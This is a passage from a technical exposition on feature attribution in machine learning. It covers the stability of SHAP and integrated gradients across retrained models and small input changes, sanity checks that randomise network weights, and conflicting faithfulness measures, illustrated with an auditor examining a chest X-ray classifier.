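The number of evaluations needed depends on $q$, which shrinks quickly as more features vary at once. Suppose an effect appears only when each of ten pixels is within a stretch covering 40% of its permitted range. Then $q = 0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that their ten-pixel example needs roughly 20,000 evaluations. With this $q$, 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. The calculation assumes the whole region with the effect lies inside the permitted range. If the effect is centred on a corner of that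 range, half of each stretch falls outside, $q$ drops to $0.2^{10}$, and 90% sensitivity takes more than 22 million evaluations.

Cheon and colleagues apply the same idea to loans. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the fraction of feasible changes to it that would get the applicant approved:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approved} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr),$$

where $A_j(x)$ is the set of feasible changes to feature $j$, together with any knock-on effects on other features. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. With two loans or none the model would approve them, but with one loan it would not, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1, while age can't change and scores 0. When there were too many changes to list, Cheon and colleagues sampled 500. If all 500 fail, one can be 99% confident that fewer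 than 1% of the feasible changes would succeed.

Every feature can score zero even when changing two features together would get an applicant approved. On the heloc data, this was the case for 36.8% of the applicants whom the logistic regression rejected. Another 22.2% had no feasible route to approval, and SHAP produced a list of reasons for them as well.

Like the auditor's grey square, a query can create an unrealistic input, so somebody has to decide which changes to permit. No finite number of samples can prove that the model ignores the token. If 20,000 random tokens leave the score unchanged, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 6,700 permitted tokens would change it. That is good evidence about tokens that turn up by chance, but much weaker evidence about a token designed to change the score.

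## Do attributions survive retraining and small changes?

Hospitals retrain their models, and X-rays of the same patient differ slightly, so an auditor would like a finding about the token to hold after both kinds of change. An attribution is stable if it stays much the same after changes that should not affect the explanation. People use the word when comparing attributions across equally accurate models, across slightly different inputs that get the same prediction, and across different attribution methods run on one prediction.

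The axioms guarantee stability in none of these senses, because they only constrain how a method treats a fixed function. Implementation invariance comes closest, but it applies only to networks that give the same output on every possible input, and a retrained network almost never matches the old one everywhere. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ are equally accurate, but interventional SHAP credits only $x_1$ for $f$ and only $x_2$ for $g$.

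The axioms also allow attributions to jump between neighbouring inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1). The output is 1 at both inputs and each feature changes by about 1%, but all the attribution moves from the first feature to the second. The Shapley value gives (½, ½) at both inputs. If the model is continuous and the baseline is fixed, the Shapley value can't jump, because it is a weighted sum of model outputs, though it can still change steeply.

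### Equally accurate models, opposite rankings

Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when many equally accurate models use their inputs differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation then describes one arbitrary model from that set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which SHAP and IG attributions varied with the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and other work in which explanations became more stable as the training data increased.

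*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a theorem about ranking features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

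The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*: for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, $j$ has the larger attribution in some model and $k$ has the larger attribution in another. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Completeness requires it to rank one of the two features higher, say $j$, and stability requires the same order for both models. But $k$ has the larger attribution in the second model, so faithfulness requires ranking $k$ higher there. So no ranking can have all three properties.

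The proof shows only that one list cannot match two models that order the features differently. The more important step is showing that such models exist. If swapping two features leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, then swapping those inputs in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the two attributions exchanged. A training procedure that does not favor either feature produces each order half the time, so two independent runs give different orders with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

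This argument also applies to independent features with equal effects, whose ranking could flip in the same way. Correlation matters because it makes real differences between features harder to detect. In one simulation, two features whose true coefficients differed by 0.1 were ranked in opposite orders in 19% of model pairs at a correlation of 0.5, and in 50% at a correlation of 0.9. It is unclear how large the difference must be to settle the order, because for a difference of 0.2 at a correlation of 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

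On real data, the flip rate can come close to the 50% ceiling. On a standard breast cancer dataset, 50 boosted-tree models disagreed in 48% of comparisons on how to rank "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98. The ranking of two other features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped in only 2%. On data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking never flipped because age mattered about three times as much. In simulations with groups of five correlated features, rankings flipped in 48% of comparisons in one design and 16–19% in another. Rankings are therefore close to a coin flip for nearly interchangeable features, but not for correlated features in general.

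The problem is still common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair on which three or more of 20 retrained models differed from the rest. It could also affect the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. In a simulated loan pipeline with 25 models, the main reason given to 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have depended on which model the lender used.

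Attributions change more when the type of model changes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and kept only the cases on which all five predicted the same class. Even then, 35.4% of pairwise comparisons of the models' SHAP rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% differed in at least one of the top three features. For defendants whom both models rated likely to reoffend, boosted trees ranked prior convictions first and logistic regression ranked age first. One reason is that trees can represent interactions between features, while a linear model can't. But agreeing on the class is weak agreement, since predicted risks of 51% and 95% both count as "high risk".

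Thackshanaramana blames instability almost entirely on the type of model, citing an experiment in which boosted trees trained with different random seeds had perfectly correlated attributions. But changing the seed probably didn't change the trees, in which case the experiment compared a model with itself. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that XGBoost, which the experiment used, produces identical rankings for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. Neural networks do vary with the seed, and their attributions had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of Thackshanaramana's comparisons between neural networks.

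### Averaging over an ensemble

The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to train many models with different seeds and average their attributions. Interchangeable features then tend towards a tie, which gives up completeness in exchange for stability. For features that do differ, the number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

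where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models.

With 25 models, the flip rate fell below 1% in one simulation and to between 3% and 4% in another. The breast cancer pair flipped more often, in 44.8% of comparisons between single models, 45.2% between averages of 10 and 29.8% between averages of 25. The paper reports no flips between averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, so those averages were all identical unless the models were drawn with replacement. The paper's own formula requires about 120 models.

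The larger problem is that the average no longer describes the deployed model. Suppose half of all training runs produce $f = x_1$ and half produce $g = x_2$, as in the example of two equal features. The interventional attributions at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and they average to (0.25, 0.25), the same result conditional SHAP gives for either model. If the hospital has deployed $f$, the average assigns 0.25 to $x_2$, which $f$ never uses. A non-zero average proves only that at least one model in the ensemble depends on the feature.

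This could matter a great deal to the auditor. If the token always appears beside a printed label and the hospital stops printing the label, whether the classifier's scores change depends on which of the two it uses. A tie between their attributions doesn't show which. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges this limit and advises people debugging a deployed model to report that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

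### Small changes to the input

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested how attributions change when the model stays fixed and the picture changes slightly. They rotated photographs by 15 degrees, shifted them sideways by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise, or compressed them heavily. They compared two attribution maps only if the network's top class was the same for both pictures, since an attribution should change when the prediction does.

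The suite scores each pair of maps on structural similarity (how closely local patterns of light and dark match), the rank correlation of all the attributions, and the overlap between the 100 largest. The composite score is the unweighted average of the three. Besides IG and LIME, the test included GradientSHAP, a gradient-based member of the SHAP family, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. The results below are for ImageNet photographs, averaged over four networks. The paper rescales rank correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts it back to the usual scale, where zero means no correlation, and gives the overlap as an approximate count.

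| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Shared among top 100 | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 48 | 0.72 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 13 | 0.33 |

IG's map keeps its general look, but its ranking of pixels is mostly lost. This isn't too surprising, since noise in a pixel changes its distance from the baseline, which directly affects its attribution. It is safer to use an IG map to identify a rough region than to single out the ten brightest pixels.

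The scores probably understate the stability of the finer maps, because the suite compares maps position by position without undoing the rotation or shift. A map that correctly followed the object across the picture would lose points. This affects Grad-CAM less, because its grid can be as coarse as 7 by 7 on an image 224 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift is smaller than one cell. Attributions were less stable under rotations and shifts than under changes in brightness and noise (composite scores of 0.50 and 0.56), but the scoring may explain part of that difference.

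It is also unclear how many pictures passed the filter. One table gives the highest survival rate for each of the five changes, and those rates average 41%, but a second table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet. The results for the other two datasets deserve less weight because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks for them. They also stress that stability is not the same as faithfulness. A method that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect stability score.

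### Several methods, one prediction

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods can disagree about the sign of an attribution even when the model and input are fixed. In its example, a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP and IG both give the patient's glucose level a positive attribution, but SHAP gives body mass index (BMI) a negative attribution and IG gives it a positive one.

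These two attributions needn't conflict. SHAP and IG may be using different baselines for the patient, and changing the baseline can reverse a sign, as it did for the investor's second investment. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two other sources of disagreement: how methods divide credit for interactions and how they treat correlated features. It proposes reducing both by splitting the data into regions where they matter less.

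Attribution methods usually disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and co-authors in which the median rank correlation between methods explaining the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites the same group's finding that 84% of practitioners run into conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, because the choice depends on which axioms one prefers. That is fair when nobody has specified what question the attributions should answer. But an auditor who asks whether the score would fall if a given token changed can check each method's answer by running the model. Vaguer questions are harder to settle, because measures of faithfulness also disagree with one another.

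### When a changed attribution is correct

The simplest test for a fault in an attribution method is to run it again on the same model and inputs. Any difference is then noise in the method. *The Attribution Impossibility* did this with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, on a neural network trained on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 11% were unstable over 20 repetitions with 50 background cases, and 4% with 200. When the network was retrained 20 times instead, 87% were unstable. More computation could reduce the sampling noise, but most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

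If the function has changed, its attributions often should change too. Rawal and colleagues make this a principle for judging explanations. They hold that when the model changes, a measure of explanation quality should not always prefer the old explanation. Attributions often should change with the input as well. In the min example, IG's jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) reflects a real change in which feature limits the output.

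Stable attributions can be a sign that a method is insensitive to differences between models. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP identified different top features for two comparably accurate models in 10–12% of comparisons, while LIME almost never did. LIME's local linear fits tended to select the same dominant feature whichever model they were approximating. Developers can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so a reassuring attribution doesn't rule out deceit.

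When an attribution map changes after retraining, it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from the model if the attribution method could also be responsible. Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned three networks on chest X-rays and measured the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the steadiest maps, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the steadiest maps, with 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. The third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods. A developer could therefore make InceptionV3 look steadier by reporting only the LayerCAM result, which is why Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the attribution method. Neither method's overlap scores show how much the networks' use of the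 images changed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* goes further and concludes that using SHAP on a single model to look for discrimination by proxy is provably unreliable when features are collinear, because the result depends on the training seed. This conflates claims about a trained network with claims about the training procedure. Auditors who reach opposite conclusions about two networks trained from different seeds may both be right, because the networks are different functions. A non-zero interventional attribution still proves that the audited network depends on the feature, even if retraining would give a different result. The theorem does undermine conclusions about the training procedure drawn from a single network.

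A claim about the training procedure needs a sample of runs. If the auditor retrains the classifier 20 times and every network depends on the token, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 86% of such runs would produce a network that does.

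## Does the attribution depend on what the model learned?

A method that ignored the model, such as an edge detector, would give identical maps after retraining. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, so on a chest X-ray it would trace the ribs, the heart and the hospital token in the same way for every classifier, trained or not. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared edge-detector output with the maps of popular attribution methods and found some of them strikingly similar. Anyone judging a map by eye could therefore mistake the outline of an object for evidence of what the network relied on.

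### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The weight test starts with a trained network and its attribution map for a picture. The tester replaces the weights of the top layer, which turns internal features into class scores, with random numbers and computes the map again. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left. A variant randomises one layer at a time while the other layers keep their learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing.

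In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can do this only by memorising, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. The tester then compares its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, they don't depend on the relationship between pictures and labels. If they differ, the labels may not be the cause, because retraining on the true labels from a new seed can also change the maps. To attribute the difference to the labels, the tester would have to show that such retraining changes the maps less.

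The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, did not change in the weight test on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. In the label test, Guided Backprop's map changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive attribution.

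IG gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, the bird remained visible in the IG map after several blocks of Inception had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also stayed correlated with the original ranking, but the correlation for signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### How integrated gradients prints the picture

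Both halves of this result follow from the formula for IG, which multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. Randomising the weights turns the average gradient into noise but leaves $x_i - x'_i$ unchanged, so the map becomes a noisy copy of the picture.

A linear model makes this exact. Suppose two untrained models have independent random weights $w_i$ and $u_i$ that average zero. Their attributions for pixel $i$ are $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ and $u_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The product of the two is $w_iu_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, which averages zero, so the signed attributions are uncorrelated. The absolute sizes are another matter, because

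$$\log|\phi_i| = \log|x_i - x'_i| + \log|w_i|,$$

and both models share the first term. If $V$ is the variance of that term across pixels and $W$ is the variance of the second, the log sizes have an expected correlation of about $V/(V+W)$. The more the pixels vary in their distance from the baseline, the more strongly the picture shows through.

No axiom forbids this, and for linear models three of them together require it. Linearity splits the model into one term per feature, dummy keeps each term's credit on its own feature, and completeness sets the amount at $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The axioms do rule out the edge detector, because dummy requires a blank map when every weight is zero, and an edge detector would still outline the ribs.

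The dispute over IG began with an earlier paper by Adebayo and three of the same colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied in *A Note about*, which traced a correlation of nearly 1 on MNIST to two choices in the analysis. The first was to include black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture. With a black baseline, any network gives these pixels zero attribution, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists that are zero in the same half of their entries and have random positive values elsewhere already have a correlation above 0.8. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by two unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the picture accounts for essentially all of what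 remained. The second choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

Sundararajan and Taly also point out that the total of the attributions, which completeness ties to the score, shrank towards zero as they randomised the network. A heatmap hides this shrinkage if the software rescales every map to full brightness. They say that none of this shows IG to be trustworthy. They have a good case that the attribution values depend on the weights, but Adebayo and colleagues are right about the heatmaps people usually look at.

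Removing the factor $x_i - x'_i$ removes much of the input's imprint on the attribution map, but the attributions then no longer satisfy completeness. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed it for Inception and found that the structural similarity between original and randomised maps dropped by almost half. On text the factor hardly mattered. With BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the similarity fell to about zero with or without it. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the attributions over that list, so positive and negative values largely cancel.

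The effect could be serious on an X-ray. With a white baseline, a pure white token gets zero attribution whatever the model. Even an untrained network would tend to give its largest absolute attributions to the dark, air-filled lungs and the air around the body, because they differ most from white. The auditor's reassuring map, bright over the lungs and dark over the token, could therefore have come from a network that had never seen an X-ray.

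### Methods that lose the later layers

Other methods fail the weight test because of how they pass credit backwards. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied eight methods that replace the gradient with their own rules, including Guided Backprop, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. For every method except DeepLIFT, the maps were nearly independent of the later layers.

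Several of these rules, including one version of LRP, pass back only positive credit. Each layer then multiplies the credit by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix that gives the same pattern of credit whatever the starting point. For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its credit to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. All the credit starts on the left unit to explain "cat", or on the right unit to explain "dog". After one layer, the left unit has 0.67 of the credit for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog". After ten layers, it has 0.50001 and 0.49999.

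Sixt and colleagues found this in VGG-16, an image network with sixteen layers of weights. For a picture of a cat and a dog, this version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The rule conserves credit from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb, so its attributions can add up correctly and still be useless for telling the classes apart. Gradients, and therefore IG, don't converge this way because they include negative values.

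*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more charitably, as representing the input information that the network uses rather than a score for each input. That may be so, but identical maps for "cat" and "dog" still don't show a user why the network chose one over the other.

### When the map should stay the same

An attribution map that stays similar when the model's weights are randomised isn't always wrong. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too because there is nothing else in the image. The maps could then be similar because of the task rather than a fault in the method.

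To check, they built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps looked different from an untrained network's. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

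These experiments show that Guided Backprop can depend on the weights. They don't show that it depends on all of them, because training on a new task changes both the early and late layers, and the evidence is a few maps judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both pass the redesigned version.

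The model matters as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised networks that locate objects in photographs and scored how much the saliency maps changed. Guided Backprop scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop discards nothing there and behaves like the plain gradient. The scores are visual judgements of 15 detections, but this explanation doesn't depend on them.

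Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that some attributions should stay the same when a network is randomised from the top. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which does badly on the test. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, still trained, and $g$ is the upper layers, now random. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever the weights in $g$. If the lower layers of the pneumonia classifier didn't respond to the token, the dummy axiom would require zero attribution for it both before and after the randomisation, and a method that changed the token's attribution would be wrong.

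Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues prove that when random weights combine a group of large activations with a group of small ones, the small group seldom dominates. If the groups are the same size and one has activations ten times as large, the weaker group makes the larger contribution in absolute value only about 6% of the time. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomising one layer near the top left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals and barely changed LRP's maps. We would expect this from linearity, because if the output is roughly $A(x) + B(x)$ and only $A$ has new weights, the attributions for $B$ must stay the same.

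This is a good defence of maps that partly persist while the lower layers are intact. It is a weaker defence of Guided Backprop, whose maps survived in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues when no learned weights remained. Even without learned weights, a map that shows edges might be accurate. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single random $3\times3$ filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. Away from the border, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active, so it is constant across a uniform region and changes at edges. The trained and untrained networks may both respond differently to edges than to uniform regions. But an auditor still can't use a map that is accurate for both to determine which one the hospital has.

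### Noise gets an excellent score

The other problem is how to measure change. Many of these tests use structural similarity, which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given average brightnesses and if negative covariances are excluded, maps with zero covariance minimise the expected score. Independent noise has zero covariance. With pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the usual $C$ of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.005, where identical patches would score 1. A random number generator that never looks at the model or the picture would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

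Running the generator twice on the same network would show that its output is random. This check wouldn't work for gradients, because they are repeatable. But gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, and they may do well on the weight test partly for that reason. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP, which do poorly on the weight test, beat the gradient and IG when methods were judged by how far the score fell after highly ranked regions were covered up. That measure also has problems, but the disagreement is a reason not to use the weight test to rank methods.

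Other similarity measures mislead in other ways, and a researcher could report either a pass or a failure by choosing the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. After complete randomisation, the top tenth of patches overlapped with the original by only 0.109, about what chance would give, yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest a failure. Cosine similarity tends to be high for maps without negative values. Two independent maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of 0.75, and flatter maps score higher. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of LRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, while its structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

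### The weight test on transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied the weight test to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 565 photographs. The table compares maps from the trained and the randomised network. The rank correlation uses absolute attributions, and the edge similarity compares edge directions in the two maps.

| Method | Rank correlation | Edge similarity |
|---|---|---|
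| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to transformers) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| IG | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.13 | 0.87 |

IG's attribution maps reproduce the input image here too, and so do KernelSHAP's, for a different reason. To save computation, KernelSHAP treats patches of similar colour as single features, and the borders of the patches follow the edges in the photograph. Every pixel in a patch gets the same attribution, so the outlines appear whatever the weights are. If a KernelSHAP map neatly outlines the hospital token, the neat outline comes from how the software divided the image. The test also left the normalisation layers, the position codes and some of the attention weights at their trained values, so it was not quite complete.

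The method that changed least was the reformulation of LRP in *Playing the Network Backward*, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The paper also compares the routes by which credit travels back through the network. These differed between the trained and randomised networks about as much as between two random ones. So although the final map still fails, as the paper acknowledges, a method's internal calculation can depend heavily on the weights even if much of that information is lost in the map.

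*GeoXplain* (2026) tested the weather-forecasting model Aurora. Every method's maps collapsed once the randomisation reached the input layers, and IG's became almost constant. The comparison included the overall size of the attributions, which a rescaled heatmap would hide. There is no agreed threshold for passing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats correlations below 0.5 as a large change, although the correlations levelled off as the randomisation continued.

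### What a failure or a pass is worth

A failure is informative if the network's outputs have changed. Otherwise the map may be right to stay the same. Implementation invariance requires the map to stay the same when the weights change but the function doesn't, as when two hidden units swap places along with all their connections. But if the outputs have changed a great deal and the map hasn't, the map can't be evidence for anything that is true of one network and false of the other, so the method is unsuitable for debugging that network. An untrained network almost certainly responds to the token, because the effects of its random weights are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If its map is dark over the token, a dark patch in the trained network's map is no evidence that the trained network's output doesn't depend on the token.

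Passing establishes much less, because a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative, as Sarpong and Commey note. Noise is the extreme case. The comparison is also between a working network and a ruined one, while the auditor has to distinguish two working classifiers, one that uses the token and one that doesn't, which may differ far less. IG can pass the test and still give the same attribution to models A and B from earlier, whose outputs move in opposite directions when the feature increases. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the attribution.

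As a check on a particular map, though, randomisation takes little compute and needs no retraining. The auditor can randomise a copy of the pneumonia classifier, confirm that its scores have changed, and draw its maps with the same baseline and colour scale. If those maps are also bright over the lungs and dark over the token, the auditor should withdraw the report.

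## What counts as a faithful attribution?

Randomising the weights can expose a map that has nothing to do with the model, but a map that passes this test may still describe the model incorrectly. Researchers therefore try to measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model. Most measures change the features that an attribution ranks highly, run the model again, and compare the new score with what the attribution suggests it should be. The measures differ in how they change the features and compare the scores, and they can rank the same attributions in opposite orders.

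### Six measures

Let $f$ be the model's score for the class it predicts on input $x$. For a group of features $S$, write $x^{S}$ for $x$ with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus S}$ for $x$ with them removed. Removing a feature means leaving out a word or replacing a pixel with a value such as black or the average colour.

*RISE* (2018) evaluates heatmaps by deletion and insertion. Deletion blacks out pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records the model's score after each step. If the attribution ranks the important pixels first, the score should drop sharply early on. Insertion restores the pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and the score should recover early.

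*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that select part of a text as the reason for their answer, introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when it is given only the selected words, and comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when it is given the text without them. To apply these measures to an attribution, one selects the highest-ranked words. *ERASER* averages the results over selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 50%.

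Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast. Let $I$ be a random change that one subtracts from the input, and let $a_i$ be the attribution per unit of change in feature $i$, such as the gradient, or IG without the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(a\cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

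where $a \cdot I$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts and the square bracket is the drop that occurs.

The last measure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), trains new networks on data with the highest-ranked features removed. In the table, $R$ is a fixed set of features, and $T$ is a set that starts with the highest-ranked feature and grows to include all of them.

| Measure | Quantity | Better | Claim it tests |
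|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Area under $f(x^{\setminus T})$ as $T$ grows | Low | The score falls quickly without the top features |
| Insertion | Area under $f(x^{T})$ as $T$ grows | High | The top features quickly restore the score |
| Sufficiency | $f(x) - f(x^{R})$ | Low | The selected features support the prediction by themselves |
| Comprehensiveness | $f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R})$ | High | The prediction needs the selected features |
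| Infidelity | Mean squared error of the forecast | Low | The attributions predict how far each change moves the score |
| ROAR | Accuracy of networks trained without $T$ | Low | The data are less informative about the label without the top features |

### Why completeness is not on the list

Completeness also compares attributions with a real change in output, but it can't serve as a seventh measure because a method designed to satisfy it will pass on every model. For example, a rule that gives all of $f(x) - f(x')$ to the top-left pixel and zero to the others is useless, yet it is complete for every network and every picture, just as IG is.

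Yeh and colleagues show that completeness is equivalent to zero infidelity when the only change considered is $I = x - x'$, which moves the input all the way back to the baseline. This is a weak constraint, because it is a single equation and a picture with thousands of pixels has thousands of attributions that can be adjusted to satisfy it.

Models A and B from earlier show what we miss if we test only the move back to the baseline. IG per unit of change is ½ in both models, and its infidelity for that move is zero. If the feature instead rises by 0.5, IG predicts that both outputs will rise by 0.25, but they move in opposite directions. The infidelity is then 0.06 for A and 0.56 for B.

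The best method also depends on how the input is changed. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for removing one whole feature at a time, and the Shapley value for removing groups of features with certain probabilities. In general, the best attribution comes from a least-squares regression of output changes on input changes. A developer who chooses both the method and the changes can therefore guarantee a good score, a weakness that completeness shares.

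### One classifier, two winners

Suppose an X-ray classifier has three features, each either present (1) or removed (0). Feature 1 is the hospital token, feature 2 is a printed label that also identifies the hospital, and feature 3 is a shadow on the lung. The score is

$$f = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0.6\,x_1,\ 0.4\,x_2) + 0.5\,x_3\bigr),$$

so the label is a weaker substitute for the token. With everything present the score is 1. Keeping only the token gives 0.6 and keeping only the shadow gives 0.5. Removing the token leaves 0.9, because the label takes over, while removing the shadow leaves 0.6.

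If an explanation may name only one feature, sufficiency favours the token, with a loss of 0.4 against 0.5 for the shadow. Comprehensiveness favours the shadow, with a loss of 0.4 against 0.1 for the token. Both results are exact. The token alone can produce most of the score, but removing it hardly lowers the score while the label is present. An auditor who used only comprehensiveness could easily conclude that the classifier barely uses the token.

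The same conflict affects the choice between attribution methods. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), IG gives (0.55, 0, 0.45) and the Shapley value gives (0.35, 0.20, 0.45). IG ranks the token first and the Shapley value ranks the shadow first.

| Measure | Better | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the top feature | Low | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Insertion | High | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | High | 0.10 | 0.40 |
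| Deletion | Low | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Low | 0.067 | 0.035 |

IG does better on the first two comparisons and the Shapley value does better on the other three. Occlusion, which gives (0.1, 0, 0.4), does better than both on the last measure, with an infidelity of zero. No complete method could match it here, because the three drops add up to 0.5 and complete attributions must add up to 1.

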